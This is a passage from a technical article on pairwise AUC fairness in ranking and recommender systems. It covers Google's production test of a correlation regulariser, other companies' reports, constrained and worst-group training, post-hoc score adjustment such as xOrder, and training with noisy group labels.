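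Zhang and colleagues' main version counts only the exposure of the top K items. Whether an item is in the top K is also a yes-or-no value that gives no training signal, so they learn the score of item K + 1 as a threshold and pass each item's distance from it through an S-shaped curve. This addresses the AUC's insensitivity to the top of the list, but the penalty itself doesn't use clicks or relevance, which the ranking loss handles.

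### The missing weight

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* criticises Beutel and colleagues' objective for adding the correlation without a weight. This leaves no parameters to tune, but the engineer also can't control the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, as they could with Zafar and colleagues' limit c or the λ of the classification paper.

The penalty's effective weight in the published formula depends on whether engineers sum or average the usual loss. The formula sums the loss over all examples, while the correlation is at most 1. If the loss averages 0.2 per example, it totals 200 over a batch of 1,000, and reducing the penalty from 0.3 to 0 lowers the objective by only 0.15%. If engineers average the loss instead, the same reduction is larger than the entire loss. Training could therefore do little for fairness with a summed loss and lose much of the ranking quality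 with an averaged one.

Putting λ back solves this, but the engineer then has to find a good value. In Prost and colleagues' census experiment, raising the weight on the correlation penalty cut the difference in false positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02 but lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65. Limiting the penalty also doesn't translate directly into a limit on the gap. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) trained classifiers with limits on smooth surrogates for a fairness measure and found that, when the surrogates were loose, the classifiers were less fair than the limit specified. Rescaling the surrogates brought the results much closer to the target.

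*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* points out that Beutel and colleagues consider only two groups, and that adding a separate penalty for each further group would mean tuning the weights by hand. Beutel and colleagues' classification paper shows why one penalty is not enough. A penalty for one group reduced another group's gap in false positive rates only from 1.37 times to 1.31 times, while a separate penalty for each group reduced it to 1.11 times.

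Some newer methods adjust the weight λ automatically. *FAIDER* (2026) applies a fairness penalty while a language model generates recommendations, instead of during training. In the version with a fixed weight, a larger λ made the recommendations fairer but increasingly less accurate. In another version, the engineer chooses an acceptable rate of fairness violations, and the method raises or lowers λ according to the violations observed.

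## The test on a production recommender

In 2019, Beutel and colleagues published a test of the correlation regulariser on a large, unnamed Google recommender. Their paper is still the fullest public account of the intra-group and inter-group gaps in a live system and of how the regulariser changes them.

### The system and the comparison

The ranker is a neural network that Google trains continuously on the log of its own recommendations. The test compared one sensitive subgroup (group 1), about 0.2% of all items, with all other items (group 0).

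Beutel and colleagues used half of the recorded pairs for the penalty and the other half to evaluate the models. The baseline was the production ranker, which Google had trained without considering fairness. The test model had the same architecture plus a penalty on inter-group pairs. Because a live system's data and training keep changing, they reported the results of one randomly chosen test model. This guards against reporting only the best run, but it doesn't show how much the runs differed.

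They considered the absolute accuracies too sensitive to publish, so they reported ratios. They averaged each accuracy over four levels of engagement and divided the other items' average by the subgroup's. A ratio of 1.356 means that the other items have an advantage of 35.6%.

| Advantage of the other items | Production ranker | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, by the clicked item's group | 8.3% | 2.5% |
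| Intra-group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Inter-group | 35.6% | 2.6% |

### A small overall gap beside a large inter-group gap

The production ranker's overall advantage of 8.3% is smaller than both the intra-group and the inter-group advantage, even though it combines the two, because of the weighted sum described earlier. The subgroup is so small that A(0,:) almost equals A(0,0), and A(1,:) is close to A(1,0) unless the subgroup's items cluster in the same lists. A(0,1), the cell where the other items do best, therefore has little effect on the overall figure.

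Under this approximation, the published ratios fix all four cells up to a common scale. If A(0,0) is 0.70, an invented value, then A(1,0) is 0.70/1.083, or 0.65, and A(0,1) is 1.356 times that, or 0.88. The same steps give the rest:

| | Production ranker | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A(0,0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A(1,1) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| A(0,1) | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| A(1,0) | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The second column assumes that the penalty left A(0,0) unchanged, which fits Beutel and colleagues' remark that intra-group accuracy changed little. They also mention that the penalty lowered the other items' accuracy against the subgroup to about their accuracy among themselves. The reconstruction gives 0.70 for both accuracies without using the second remark, so the approximation is probably reasonable.

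Beutel and colleagues saw the production ranker's high A(0,1) as a sign that it was using the difference between the two kinds of item. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* mistakenly attributes this high accuracy to the subgroup, which makes the subgroup look better served than it was.

Averaging over engagement levels also shrank the overall gap. The production ranker placed the subgroup's clicked items too low when users engaged little afterwards but slightly too high when they engaged a lot, and these differences partly cancel. The inter-group gap appeared at all four engagement levels.

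### Near-identical items within the subgroup

At least part of the intra-group gap had a more benign cause. The subgroup is small and its items are similar to each other, while the other items are far more varied and so easier to tell apart. When Beutel and colleagues removed comparisons between highly similar subgroup items, they found no meaningful difference between the groups.

In the reconstruction, A(1,1) is 0.61 instead of 0.70. This would happen if 45% of the subgroup's pairs consisted of near-identical items, which the ranker ordered no better than chance, and it ordered 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. Users lose little when the ranker misorders two near-identical items, but the mistake can matter to the people who made them.

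The penalty used only inter-group pairs, so it could not be expected to narrow this gap. The rise from 14.9% to 16.7% may be noise, since such a small subgroup has few intra-group pairs and the ratios were published without standard errors.

### How the gap closed

To see how the penalty worked, Beutel and colleagues compared the percentage of inter-group pairs in which the user clicked the subgroup item with the percentage in which the ranker placed the subgroup item higher, which they call exposure.

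Users clicked the subgroup item less often than its rival at nearly all levels of engagement, and about equally often at the highest. The production ranker placed the subgroup item higher at about the same rate as users clicked it. A ranker that tracks click rates in this way makes equally many mistakes in each direction. If p is the share of pairs in which the user clicks the subgroup item, the ranker places that item higher in a share

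p · A(1,0) + (1 − p) · (1 − A(0,1))

of the pairs. Setting this equal to p gives

p · (1 − A(1,0)) = (1 − p) · (1 − A(0,1))

The left side counts the clicked subgroup items that rank too low, and the right side counts the other clicked items that rank too low. Since users click the subgroup item less often, the same number of mistakes is a larger share of its clicks. The reconstructed cells satisfy the equation if p is 0.26. Out of 100 pairs, users then click the subgroup item in 26 and the other item in 74. The ranker gets 9 pairs wrong in each set, so the error rates are 35% and 12%.

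With the penalty, the subgroup items ranked higher much more often than users clicked them, even at the lower levels of engagement. Any imperfect ranker that meets the inter-group criterion has to do this for a group with fewer clicks. If both inter-group accuracies equal a, the share of pairs in which the subgroup item ranks higher exceeds p by

(1 − a)(1 − 2p)

With a = 0.70 and p = 0.26, the excess is 0.14, so the subgroup item ranks higher in 40% of pairs although users click it in only 26%. At a = 0.90 the excess would be 0.05, and for a perfect ranker it would be zero. Beutel and colleagues link the excess to the conflict between calibration and pairwise fairness. They expect more accurate models to ease this conflict, and until then they consider it "a reasonable trade-off".

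In the reconstruction, for every 100 mixed pairs, the penalty corrected about one mistake against the subgroup and added about 13 against the other items. If A(0,0) is 0.60 instead of 0.70, the penalty still added about nine mistakes for each one it corrected. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because accuracy fell for the other items, not because it rose for the subgroup.

However, counting pairs makes the penalty look more harmful to individual items than it is. A list of 500 candidates would contain about one subgroup item. If a user wants that item, the increase in A(1,0) from 0.65 to 0.68 moves it up about 18 places, because it is ranked against 499 others. If the user wants any other item, the fall in A(0,1) moves that item down less than a fifth of a place on average, because only one of the items it is ranked against comes from the subgroup.

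### Why neutral engagement is weak evidence

Beutel and colleagues report that the penalty had a neutral effect on overall engagement in most of their live experiments. They do not describe the exceptions or say whether the penalised model ever replaced the production ranker.

A neutral result was likely however the penalty changed the lists it affected. If the subgroup makes up 0.2% of each candidate set, only about 0.4% of pairs are mixed. In the reconstruction, accuracy on those pairs drops by 0.12, but the overall AUC falls by about 0.0005. If the group made up 30% of the candidates, 42% of pairs would be mixed, and the same drop would lower the overall AUC by 0.05. Google's result therefore shows that a platform can apply the penalty for a tiny group with little loss in overall ranking quality, but it does not show how much quality would fall for a larger group, such as women authors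 on a social network.

The test covered one system and one subgroup. There are no figures on the people who made the subgroup's items, such as whether they gained readers or produced more, and no long-run results. Long-run results could differ from the short-run ones because the ranker learns from its own recommendations. After months with the penalty, the log would contain more impressions of subgroup items, which might make the ranker's predictions for them more accurate. Users might also lose interest in a feed that shows them more items they do not want.

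The cause of the 35.6% gap is also uncertain. The metric pools queries from all users, and the 2019 test did not adjust for differences between the groups' audiences. The reversal that Prost and colleagues found in a recommender of similar design shows that this can matter. In a simpler experiment, they moved one random item high up the list, kept the cases where the user was satisfied with it, and looked up where the ranker had originally placed it. Nobody has published the same check for the 2019 system, so part of its gap may come from users whom the ranker serves badly in general.

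### Later reports from Google

Wang and colleagues used a similar design to measure the inter-group gap in a production recommender, and they did publish absolute accuracies. A clicked item from one group outranked an unclicked item from the other 58.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% when the groups were reversed. The ratio is 1.26, so a large inter-group gap also appeared outside the 2019 test.

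They also trained the system to close the gap, using the kernel penalty described earlier instead of the correlation and applying it separately to each of the ranker's three predictions. Penalising only one prediction left a gap of 0.067 to 0.088 in the merged score, while penalising all three left 0.013. Separate penalties are useful for companies where different teams build the predictions, because each team can train its own part. The starting gap is not exactly comparable, because the continuously trained system had changed in the meantime.

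Wang and colleagues report only the gaps for the trained models, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from lower accuracy for the better-served group. Their simulations suggest that some of it did. When they matched the two groups' score distributions in all three predictions, the lower accuracy rose from 0.586 to 0.678 and the higher one fell from 0.741 to 0.655. Matching the margins instead kept the higher accuracy at 0.741 and raised the lower one to 0.763, but that simulation used information about which item the user clicked, which a live ranker doesn't have when it scores the items.

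Beutel is an author of all these Google papers. As of December 2026, no other company has published a production test of the intra-group and inter-group AUCs or of the correlation regulariser, so there is no independent replication.

### What other companies have published

*Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) reports a live test of a different metric and method on LinkedIn's feature that suggests people to connect with. Members who rarely use the site receive fewer invitations, so the training data contain less about them and the model can favour frequent users. LinkedIn adjusted the scores of the top 100 candidates so that people who would receive an invitation had the same distribution of scores in both groups.

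In LinkedIn's A/B test, which compared randomly assigned users, infrequent members received 5.72% more invitations, and the number of invitations that led to a connection rose by 4.85%. Frequent members saw no statistically significant change. A version that also equalised the scores of people who would not get an invitation raised these numbers by only 2.77% and 2.26%. The test is better evidence than Google's that the recommended people benefited, because it counted the invitations they received. But LinkedIn's method would not have worked for Google, because LinkedIn knows how active every member is, whereas Google knew the group of only a few items.

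LinkedIn's later policy would probably rule out building a penalty like Google's into the model. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues exclude adjustments aimed at equal outcomes for a particular group, and a ranker that places a group's items higher more often than users click them goes beyond the predictive parity they require. When a model falls short of that standard, LinkedIn first looks for remedies that need no demographic data, such as better training data. If those fail, it generally prefers to adjust finished scores rather than change the training, because engineers can see exactly what the adjustment does.

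TikTok, like Google, uses randomised data, but Dong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels*, estimate the probability that the system recommends an item when the user would like it, and compare this across groups of creators. They prove that this probability generally cannot be determined from the ordinary log. Suppose the log shows 100 recommended and liked items from each of two groups. If users would also have liked 100 unshown items from the first group but none from the second, the probability is 1/2 for the first group and 1 for the second, but the log is the same as if both were 1.

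Dong and colleagues therefore add a small amount of traffic with random recommendations. They published two weeks of logs from Japan, with 2.1 million rows from the normal system, 300,000 from the random recommendations, and a group label based on the creators' age. The measure is based on whether an item reaches the user at all, so it can detect losses at the retrieval stage that comparing pairs from a candidate set would miss.

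Few tests are public, but companies may use these metrics internally. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). Some participants worried about accidentally disclosing confidential information, so the researchers offered to take notes instead of recording. Participants struggled to define fairness for a recommender and to find time to work on it. The paper also cites earlier research that found companies may avoid looking for unfairness when the law doesn't require it, because finding some could add to their legal liability.

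## Constraints, worst-group training and score adjustment

With the correlation regulariser, an engineer cannot set in advance how small the gap should be or how far any group's accuracy may fall. For more control, an engineer can maximise AUC under a limit on the gap, train the model on whichever cell has the lowest AUC, or change one group's scores afterwards without retraining. Researchers have tested all of these methods offline, on simulated or stored data.

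### Maximising AUC within a tolerance

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* treats the gap as a constraint. With two groups and a tolerance ε, such as 0.01, the training problem is

maximise AUC, subject to A(0,1) − A(1,0) ≤ ε and A(1,0) − A(0,1) ≤ ε

An engineer can constrain the intra-group cells or the group averages A(g,:) in the same way, and can add more constraints for more groups.

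Training cannot use these quantities directly, because a tiny change in a score usually reorders no pairs and so leaves them unchanged. The training method therefore replaces the count of correct pairs with sloped functions of the margin m. For any pair, max(0, 1 + m) is at least the true value (1 if the order is right, 0 if not), and min(1, m) is at most the true value. Using the first function for one cell and the second for the cell subtracted from it gives a sloped estimate of the gap that is never smaller than the true gap.

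The sloping gap can be much too large, though. If a ranker gives every item the same score, its true gap is 0 but its sloping gap is 1. An algorithm that judged fairness by the sloping gap would keep pushing a ranker that was already fair. The researchers avoid this with a method from fair classification, which sets up a game between two players:

- The *model player* adjusts the ranker to minimise −λ₁ · (sloping AUC) + λ₂ · (sloping gap in favour of group 0 − ε) + λ₃ · (sloping gap in favour of group 1 − ε).
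- The *weight player* chooses the three weights, which add up to 1, to maximise λ₂ · (true gap in favour of group 0 − ε) + λ₃ · (true gap in favour of group 1 − ε).

Suppose the true gap is 0.28 in favour of group 0 and ε is 0.01. The weight player's payoff per unit of weight is then 0.27 for λ₂, −0.29 for λ₃ and 0 for λ₁, so weight moves to λ₂ and the model player tries to reduce the gap. Once the gap is below 0.01, the payoffs for λ₂ and λ₃ are both negative, and weight moves back to λ₁, the weight on the AUC. The engineer has to choose only the tolerance ε, because the game sets the weights.

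The game may never settle on one ranker, so the method saves 100 versions from different points in training, reduces them to at most three when there are two constraints, and picks one at random each time it ranks. For simple models, such as linear ones, a theorem bounds the average gap over this random choice on the training data. The bound is ε plus an error that shrinks as training gets longer. The average gap can be zero even when every ranker is unfair, for example when two rankers with gaps of 0.2 in opposite directions are each used half of the time.

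The theorem's guarantee on AUC is weaker because it compares the result with the best model whose *sloping* gaps are within the tolerance. Those gaps are so inflated that few models qualify, if any.

### Four cells before and after the constraint

The researchers first tried the method on 5,000 simulated queries. Each query had 11 candidates, one of which the user wanted, and each candidate had a 10% chance of belonging to group 1. The rankers were linear functions of two features and did not use the group as an input. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the inter-group gap, the cells on test data changed as follows:

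| | No constraint: unclicked from group 0 | No constraint: unclicked from group 1 | With constraint: unclicked from group 0 | With constraint: unclicked from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clicked item from group 0** | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.854 | 0.900 |
| **Clicked item from group 1** | 0.705 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.927 |

The inter-group gap fell from 0.28 to 0.01, and the overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86. A(1,0) rose by 0.20, a large gain for wanted items from group 1. Most of the loss was in A(0,0), which the constraint does not cover. Since 81% of the pairs have both items from group 0, its drop of 0.087 alone lowers the overall AUC by 0.07. The intra-group gap grew from 0.05 to 0.07, with group 0 now behind.

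A(0,0) fell because the ranker did not take an item's group as an input. Helping group 1 therefore meant changing how the ranker weighted the two features for every item, and the new weighting suited group 0 less well.

On the law school data, the model that predicts students' grade averages does have gender as an input. The constraint raised its accuracy on pairs of a man and a woman from 49.0% to 64.7% when the man had the higher average, and lowered it from 79.5% to 66.6% when the woman did. Accuracy within each gender stayed at about 65%, and the mean squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. Adding a constant to one gender's predictions would have much the same effect.

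### Results on five datasets

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* compares the constraint with several alternatives. Each entry below gives the test AUC, with the gap in brackets:

| Method | Simulated | Businesses | Wikipedia comments | W3C experts | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.93 (0.18) |
| Reweighting | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.90) | – |
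| Monotone transform | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.66 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.65) | – |
| Correlation regulariser | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.91 (0.10) |
| Constraint | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.04) |
| Worst-group training | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.14) | 0.86 (0.04) |

The business data come from an internet company that matches queries to businesses, and the gap is between the average accuracies for chains and other businesses. The Wikipedia models rank toxic comments above harmless ones, with comments containing the word "gay" as one group. The W3C models rank people by their expertise on a topic, with women and men as the groups. The crime models rank US communities with high crime rates above the others, and the gap is between pairs where the high-crime community has the larger share of Black residents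 and pairs where it has the smaller share.

On the simulated data and the Wikipedia comments, the constraint gave a higher AUC than the correlation regulariser and a gap at least as small. On the business and crime data, the regulariser kept a higher AUC but left a larger gap. In the law school task, the constraint left a gap of 0.02 and an error of 0.143, against 0.06 and 0.167 for the regulariser. However, the researchers ran the regulariser without a weight, as Beutel and colleagues published it, so each of its results shows only one of the trade-offs that tuning a weight could produce.

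The W3C data are the one case where the regulariser was ahead on both AUC (0.55) and gap (0.09). This is weak evidence because there are only 48 topics, its lead is 0.01 on each figure, and a random order has an AUC of 0.50. The uncorrected model treated gender as a strong signal of expertise. It ranked expert women above non-expert men 99.1% of the time, but expert men above non-expert women only 2.8% of the time. The regulariser, the constraint and worst-group training removed most of that gap and slightly raised the AUC, while reweighting left a gap of 0.90. The researchers think the constraint reduced overfitting, which is when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data.

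The constraint kept the gap within its tolerance of 0.01 on the simulated, business and Wikipedia data, but not on the W3C and crime data, where the test gaps were 0.10 and 0.04. It also lowered AUC by 0.12 on the crime data.

Reweighting the data is simpler than adding a constraint and can work better if the engineer knows the cause of the gap. In the Wikipedia data, 55% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9% of the others. Reweighting the harmless comments to give both groups the same balance closed nearly all of the gap, and all four cells were higher than with the constraint. Reweighting did not help on the simulated data, where the groups were already balanced because users wanted items from both equally often.

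A constraint can narrow the gap mainly by lowering accuracy for the stronger group. On the business data, the constraint lowered accuracy for chains from 0.767 to 0.715 and raised it for other businesses only from 0.706 to 0.712.

### Large pooled datasets

When every positive case competes with every negative one, as in lending, the number of pairs grows with the square of the data. A file of 100,000 applicants of whom 10,000 defaulted has 900 million pairs. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* avoids listing them by using a squared penalty on the margin. For scores s and s′ drawn independently from two sets, and a target margin c,

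average of (s − s′ − c)² = variance of s + variance of s′ + (mean of s − mean of s′ − c)²

The right-hand side needs only the mean and variance of each set, not pairs. The training algorithm keeps running estimates of the means and updates the ranker one example at a time, in whatever order the examples arrive, so computation grows in proportion to the amount of data. For linear models, the method provably comes close to the best model that meets the constraints, as measured by the squared penalty.

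The squared penalty only roughly approximates the AUC because it also penalises correctly ordered pairs with large margins. With c = 1, a margin of 3 gets the same penalty as a margin of −1, although only the first pair is in the right order. In tests on income, bank marketing and COMPAS data, the method usually gave a better trade-off than the two-player method, the correlation regulariser and Kallus and Zhou's score adjustment. It did worse on the bank data when the tolerance was small, probably because the squared penalty was too far from the true gap there.

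A recommender that uses Beutel and colleagues' randomised pairs doesn't need this shortcut, because it computes two scores per recorded pair and doesn't have to compare items across users' lists.

### Raising the lowest cell

A tolerance says how far apart the cells may be, but it doesn't say how high they should be. *Worst-group training* drops the tolerance and maximises the lowest cell instead. Yang and colleagues, who object to separate fairness equations for the reasons described earlier, include all four cells:

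maximise the smallest of A(0,0), A(0,1), A(1,0) and A(1,1)

Their algorithm also works as a game between a ranker and a set of weights:

1. Give each cell a starting weight equal to its share of all pairs.
2. Draw a batch that contains clicked and unclicked items from each group in the same proportions as the full data, so that no cell is missing.
3. Compute a smooth loss for each cell, and adjust the ranker to reduce the weighted sum of the four losses.
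4. Multiply each weight by the exponential of that cell's loss times a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat, and stop when the largest loss on separate validation data no longer improves.

Suppose the four losses are 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the weights start equal, and the step size is 1. After one round, the weight of the worst cell, with loss 0.9, rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.79 after five rounds, and the ranker would train mostly on that cell. Once the cell's loss falls below another's, that other cell becomes the worst and starts to gain weight.

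The method needs no tolerance because it doesn't require the cells to be equal. Making a strong cell worse helps only if it improves the weakest one. The researchers prove that, even for neural networks, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the ranker no longer help the worst cell. They do not prove that the remaining gap is small, or that the result carries over to new data.

Yang and colleagues compared this with a penalty on the inter-group gap, averaging 25 runs on each dataset. The Default data cover missed credit card payments, and the groups are women and men. Fairness here is the lowest cell divided by the highest, so 1 is best:

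| | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall AUC** | | | | |
| Inter-group penalty | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.738 | 0.763 |
| Worst-group training | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.741 | 0.767 |
| **Lowest cell / highest cell** | | | | |
| Inter-group penalty | 0.950 | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.952 |
| Worst-group training | 0.953 | 0.858 | 0.961 | 0.968 |

Worst-group training had the better ratio on all four datasets and the higher AUC on three. On Adult its AUC was slightly below the 0.902 of a model trained only for AUC. On COMPAS and Default it had a higher AUC than plain training, though part of that gain may come from extra training, because the algorithm started from the finished plain model. Forcing all four cells to be equal gave similar ratios but a much lower AUC.

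When the training was repeated on Adult with only some of the cells, raising the lower intra-group cell barely narrowed the inter-group gap. Raising the lower inter-group cell roughly closed that gap but did not reliably narrow the intra-group one.

The simulated data in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* most clearly show the difference between limiting gaps and raising low cells. One model had tolerances of 0.01 on both the inter-group and intra-group gaps. Another maximised the sum of the lower inter-group cell and the lower intra-group cell.

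| | Limit both gaps | Raise the lower cells |
|---|---|---|
| A(0,0) | 0.743 | 0.881 |
| A(0,1) | 0.769 | 0.930 |
| A(1,0) | 0.779 | 0.897 |
| A(1,1) | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| Overall AUC | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Both models left an intra-group gap of 0.05, and their inter-group gaps were 0.01 and 0.03. The model with tolerances was worse in every cell, so it made both groups worse off for a 0.02 difference in one gap. The same thing happened in a simulation with three groups, where average accuracies were 0.70 to 0.73 with the tolerance and 0.88 to 0.95 without it.

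Worst-group training works poorly when no ranker could do well on the lowest cell. In the reconstruction of Google's recommender, the lowest cell was A(1,1), at least partly because the subgroup's items were so alike. Worst-group training would put most of its weight on telling near-identical items apart, at the expense of the inter-group cell that mattered more. A tiny group makes this worse, because the weights would depend on noise in a few pairs. An engineer can leave such a cell out, as the benchmark's worst-group version does by maximising the lowest of A(0,1), A(1,0) and the overall AUC.

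### Changing the scores after training

The cheapest method leaves the trained ranker as it is. Kallus and Zhou apply an increasing S-shaped function to the disadvantaged group's scores:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α · score − 2)))

They search for the α between 0 and 5 that brings the cross-group AUCs closest together. For COMPAS, the best α was 4.70, which raises a score of 0.3 to 0.36, 0.5 to 0.59 and 0.7 to 0.78. A Black defendant with an estimated 50% chance of not reoffending therefore ranks equally with a white defendant whose estimated chance is 59%. Because the function is increasing, it doesn't change the order within the group or either within-group AUC.

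| | Overall AUC before | Overall AUC after | Cross-group AUCs before | Cross-group AUCs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.604 and 0.813 | 0.724 and 0.716 |
| Heart disease | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.795 and 0.737 | 0.761 and 0.758 |
| German credit | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.708 and 0.802 | 0.753 and 0.760 |
| Adult | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.865 and 0.944 | 0.895 and 0.898 |

The overall AUC fell by at most 0.019, and in the heart disease data it did not fall. Kallus and Zhou present these figures to show how much distortion equal cross-group AUCs would require, not as a recommendation. In the benchmark above, their method left a gap of 0.12 on the simulated data. An S-curve from a limited range can't always make the AUCs equal.

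An engineer can also adjust scores without a search, by mapping one group's scores so that its positives have the same score distribution as the other group's positives, much as LinkedIn did for infrequent members. Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining inter-group gap then equals the difference between the within-group AUCs. This is because comparing group 0's positives with group 1's negatives now gives the same AUC as comparing group 1's own positives with them. For COMPAS, the cross-group AUCs would become 0.737 and 0.701, and the gap would shrink from 0.21 to 0.036.

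### Merging two ranked lists

Many orders can have the same inter-group gap, and some have a much higher AUC than others. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, give an example with nine items and an original gap of 0.75. Two reorderings both bring the gap to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

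Their method, xOrder, looks for the better kind. It ranks each group separately by the model's scores and then merges the two lists without changing the order inside either. The aim is to maximise

AUC − λ · (inter-group gap)

Trying every merge is hopeless, since even two lists of ten items have 184,756 possible merges. xOrder uses *dynamic programming*, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems:

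1. Set up a grid in which the point (i, j) means that the merged list so far contains the top i items of group 0 and the top j items of group 1.
2. There are only two ways to reach a point. The last item added came either from group 0 or from group 1.
3. At each point, compute the value of the objective for both ways and keep only the better partial list.
4. Continue to the far corner, where the partial list contains every item.

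Two lists of ten need only 121 grid points. The grid still takes a lot of computation for large datasets, since two groups of 50,000 items need 2.5 billion.

The merge is optimal without the fairness term (λ = 0) but may not be with it, because the method can discard a partial list that looks worse but could have led to a smaller gap at the end. If λ is very large, the gap on the data used for merging is at most 1/n, where n is the number of positives in the group with fewer positives. For example, the gap is at most 0.01 when n = 100.

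The merged list doesn't include new items, so xOrder turns the merge into a rule for changing scores. Group 0's scores stay fixed. If the merge placed two group 1 items between group 0 items with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, they get new scores of 0.7 and 0.6. xOrder scores new group 1 items by interpolation. For example, if old scores of 0.8 and 0.5 became 0.7 and 0.4, an old score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The result is again an increasing function for one group, but it can have any shape.

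Cui and colleagues tested xOrder on public data and intensive care records, where the models predicted deaths and long stays. With linear models, xOrder and the S-shaped function both brought the gap close to zero on almost every dataset, and xOrder usually kept an equal or higher AUC. The correlation regulariser and the two-player method could not make the gap small on COMPAS or on one of the hospital datasets.

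They also used RankBoost, which combines many simple rules and trains by reweighting examples. The regulariser and the two-player method do not work with it, whereas score adjustment works with any model. On Adult and COMPAS, RankBoost's scores were distributed differently in the test data than in the training data, and the S-shaped function left larger gaps than xOrder. Fitting the adjustment on data not used to train the model should reduce this problem.

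All of these tests pooled everyone into one list. For a recommender, an engineer should instead choose the adjustment by measuring its effect on recorded pairs from the same query.

### When the system needs to know an item's group

Score adjustment works only because it treats the groups differently, since applying the same increasing function to every score would leave every list unchanged. For each request, the system therefore has to look up every candidate's group before sorting. Google had too few group labels to do this in its 2019 test.

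Adjusting scores by group closes only part of the gap if the platform doesn't know every item's group. In the earlier example with normal distributions, adding 0.5 to all of group 1's scores closed an inter-group gap of 0.22. If the platform knew the group of only half of those items and raised only their scores, the gap would still be 0.11. Two posts that users want equally could then rank differently because the platform knew only one writer's group. Laws against treating people differently by group can also rule out such adjustments. Kallus and Zhou note that applications under such laws tend to use the same score threshold for every group.

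The correlation regulariser, the constraints and worst-group training use group labels only to compute the training objective, so the trained ranker can score an item without knowing its group unless the group is also an input. The W3C, crime and law school models in the benchmark took the protected attribute as an input, so they would need it for every new case.

A ranker without group labels can close a gap between groups only by changing how it uses its other inputs, which affects items in every group. This is why the constraint reduced accuracy within group 0 so much in the simulated data, whereas a score adjustment leaves both intra-group AUCs unchanged.

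### Wrong group labels

All of these methods can go wrong if the group labels are wrong. People may hide their group in a survey, and a model that guesses the group will make mistakes. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* adapts constrained training to this problem. Its constraint is that no cell's AUC may be higher than the overall AUC. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the cell AUCs, so this is possible only if they are all equal.

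The researchers prove that if a model meets this constraint for the recorded groups, then for the true groups no cell is more than γ above the overall AUC, where γ limits how much the pairs in a recorded cell differ from those in the true cell. They show that the share of the cell's pairs with at least one wrong label can serve as γ, provided that the errors do not change how common each kind of pair is. If 10% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, γ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

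This constraint limits how far a cell can rise above the overall AUC but not directly how far it can fall below, so it protects a disadvantaged group less than it seems to. Suppose A(1,0) covers 9% of the pairs and γ is only 0.02. If every other cell is 0.02 above the overall AUC, A(1,0) is 0.20 below it. The condition on the errors also fails for rare groups, because a few mislabelled items from the majority can make such a group look several times as large as it is.

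To get rid of the extra γ, the researchers require the constraint to hold under the least favourable reweighting of a cell's pairs that moves at most a share γ of the total weight. Training then alternates between improving the ranker, raising the weight on each cell that breaks the constraint, and shifting weight towards the pairs that make the violation larger.

Only a perfect ranker can satisfy this requirement as stated. Moving a share γ of the weight from wrongly ordered pairs to correctly ordered ones raises a cell's AUC by γ, so every cell would have to be at least γ below the overall AUC. That is impossible because the overall AUC is the average of the cells' AUCs. In practice the requirement can only act as a penalty, so the stronger guarantee does not cover any real model.

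The researchers tested the method by flipping 10% to 50% of the group labels in the training data. The figures below show the largest distance between any cell and the overall AUC on test data:

| | Adult, 10% flipped | Adult, 50% flipped | Bank, 10% flipped | Bank, 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AUC training | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Inter-group penalty | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
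| Worst-group training | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| Noise-aware method | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

The noise-aware method had the smallest figure in every column, but the table is poor evidence that it handles noise better. With two groups, flipping half of the labels makes them random. Yet every method did about as well with random labels as with labels that were 90% correct, so most of the improvement over plain training can't come from the labels. The results also conflict with the paper's experiment described earlier, in which gaps grew with the share of wrong labels.

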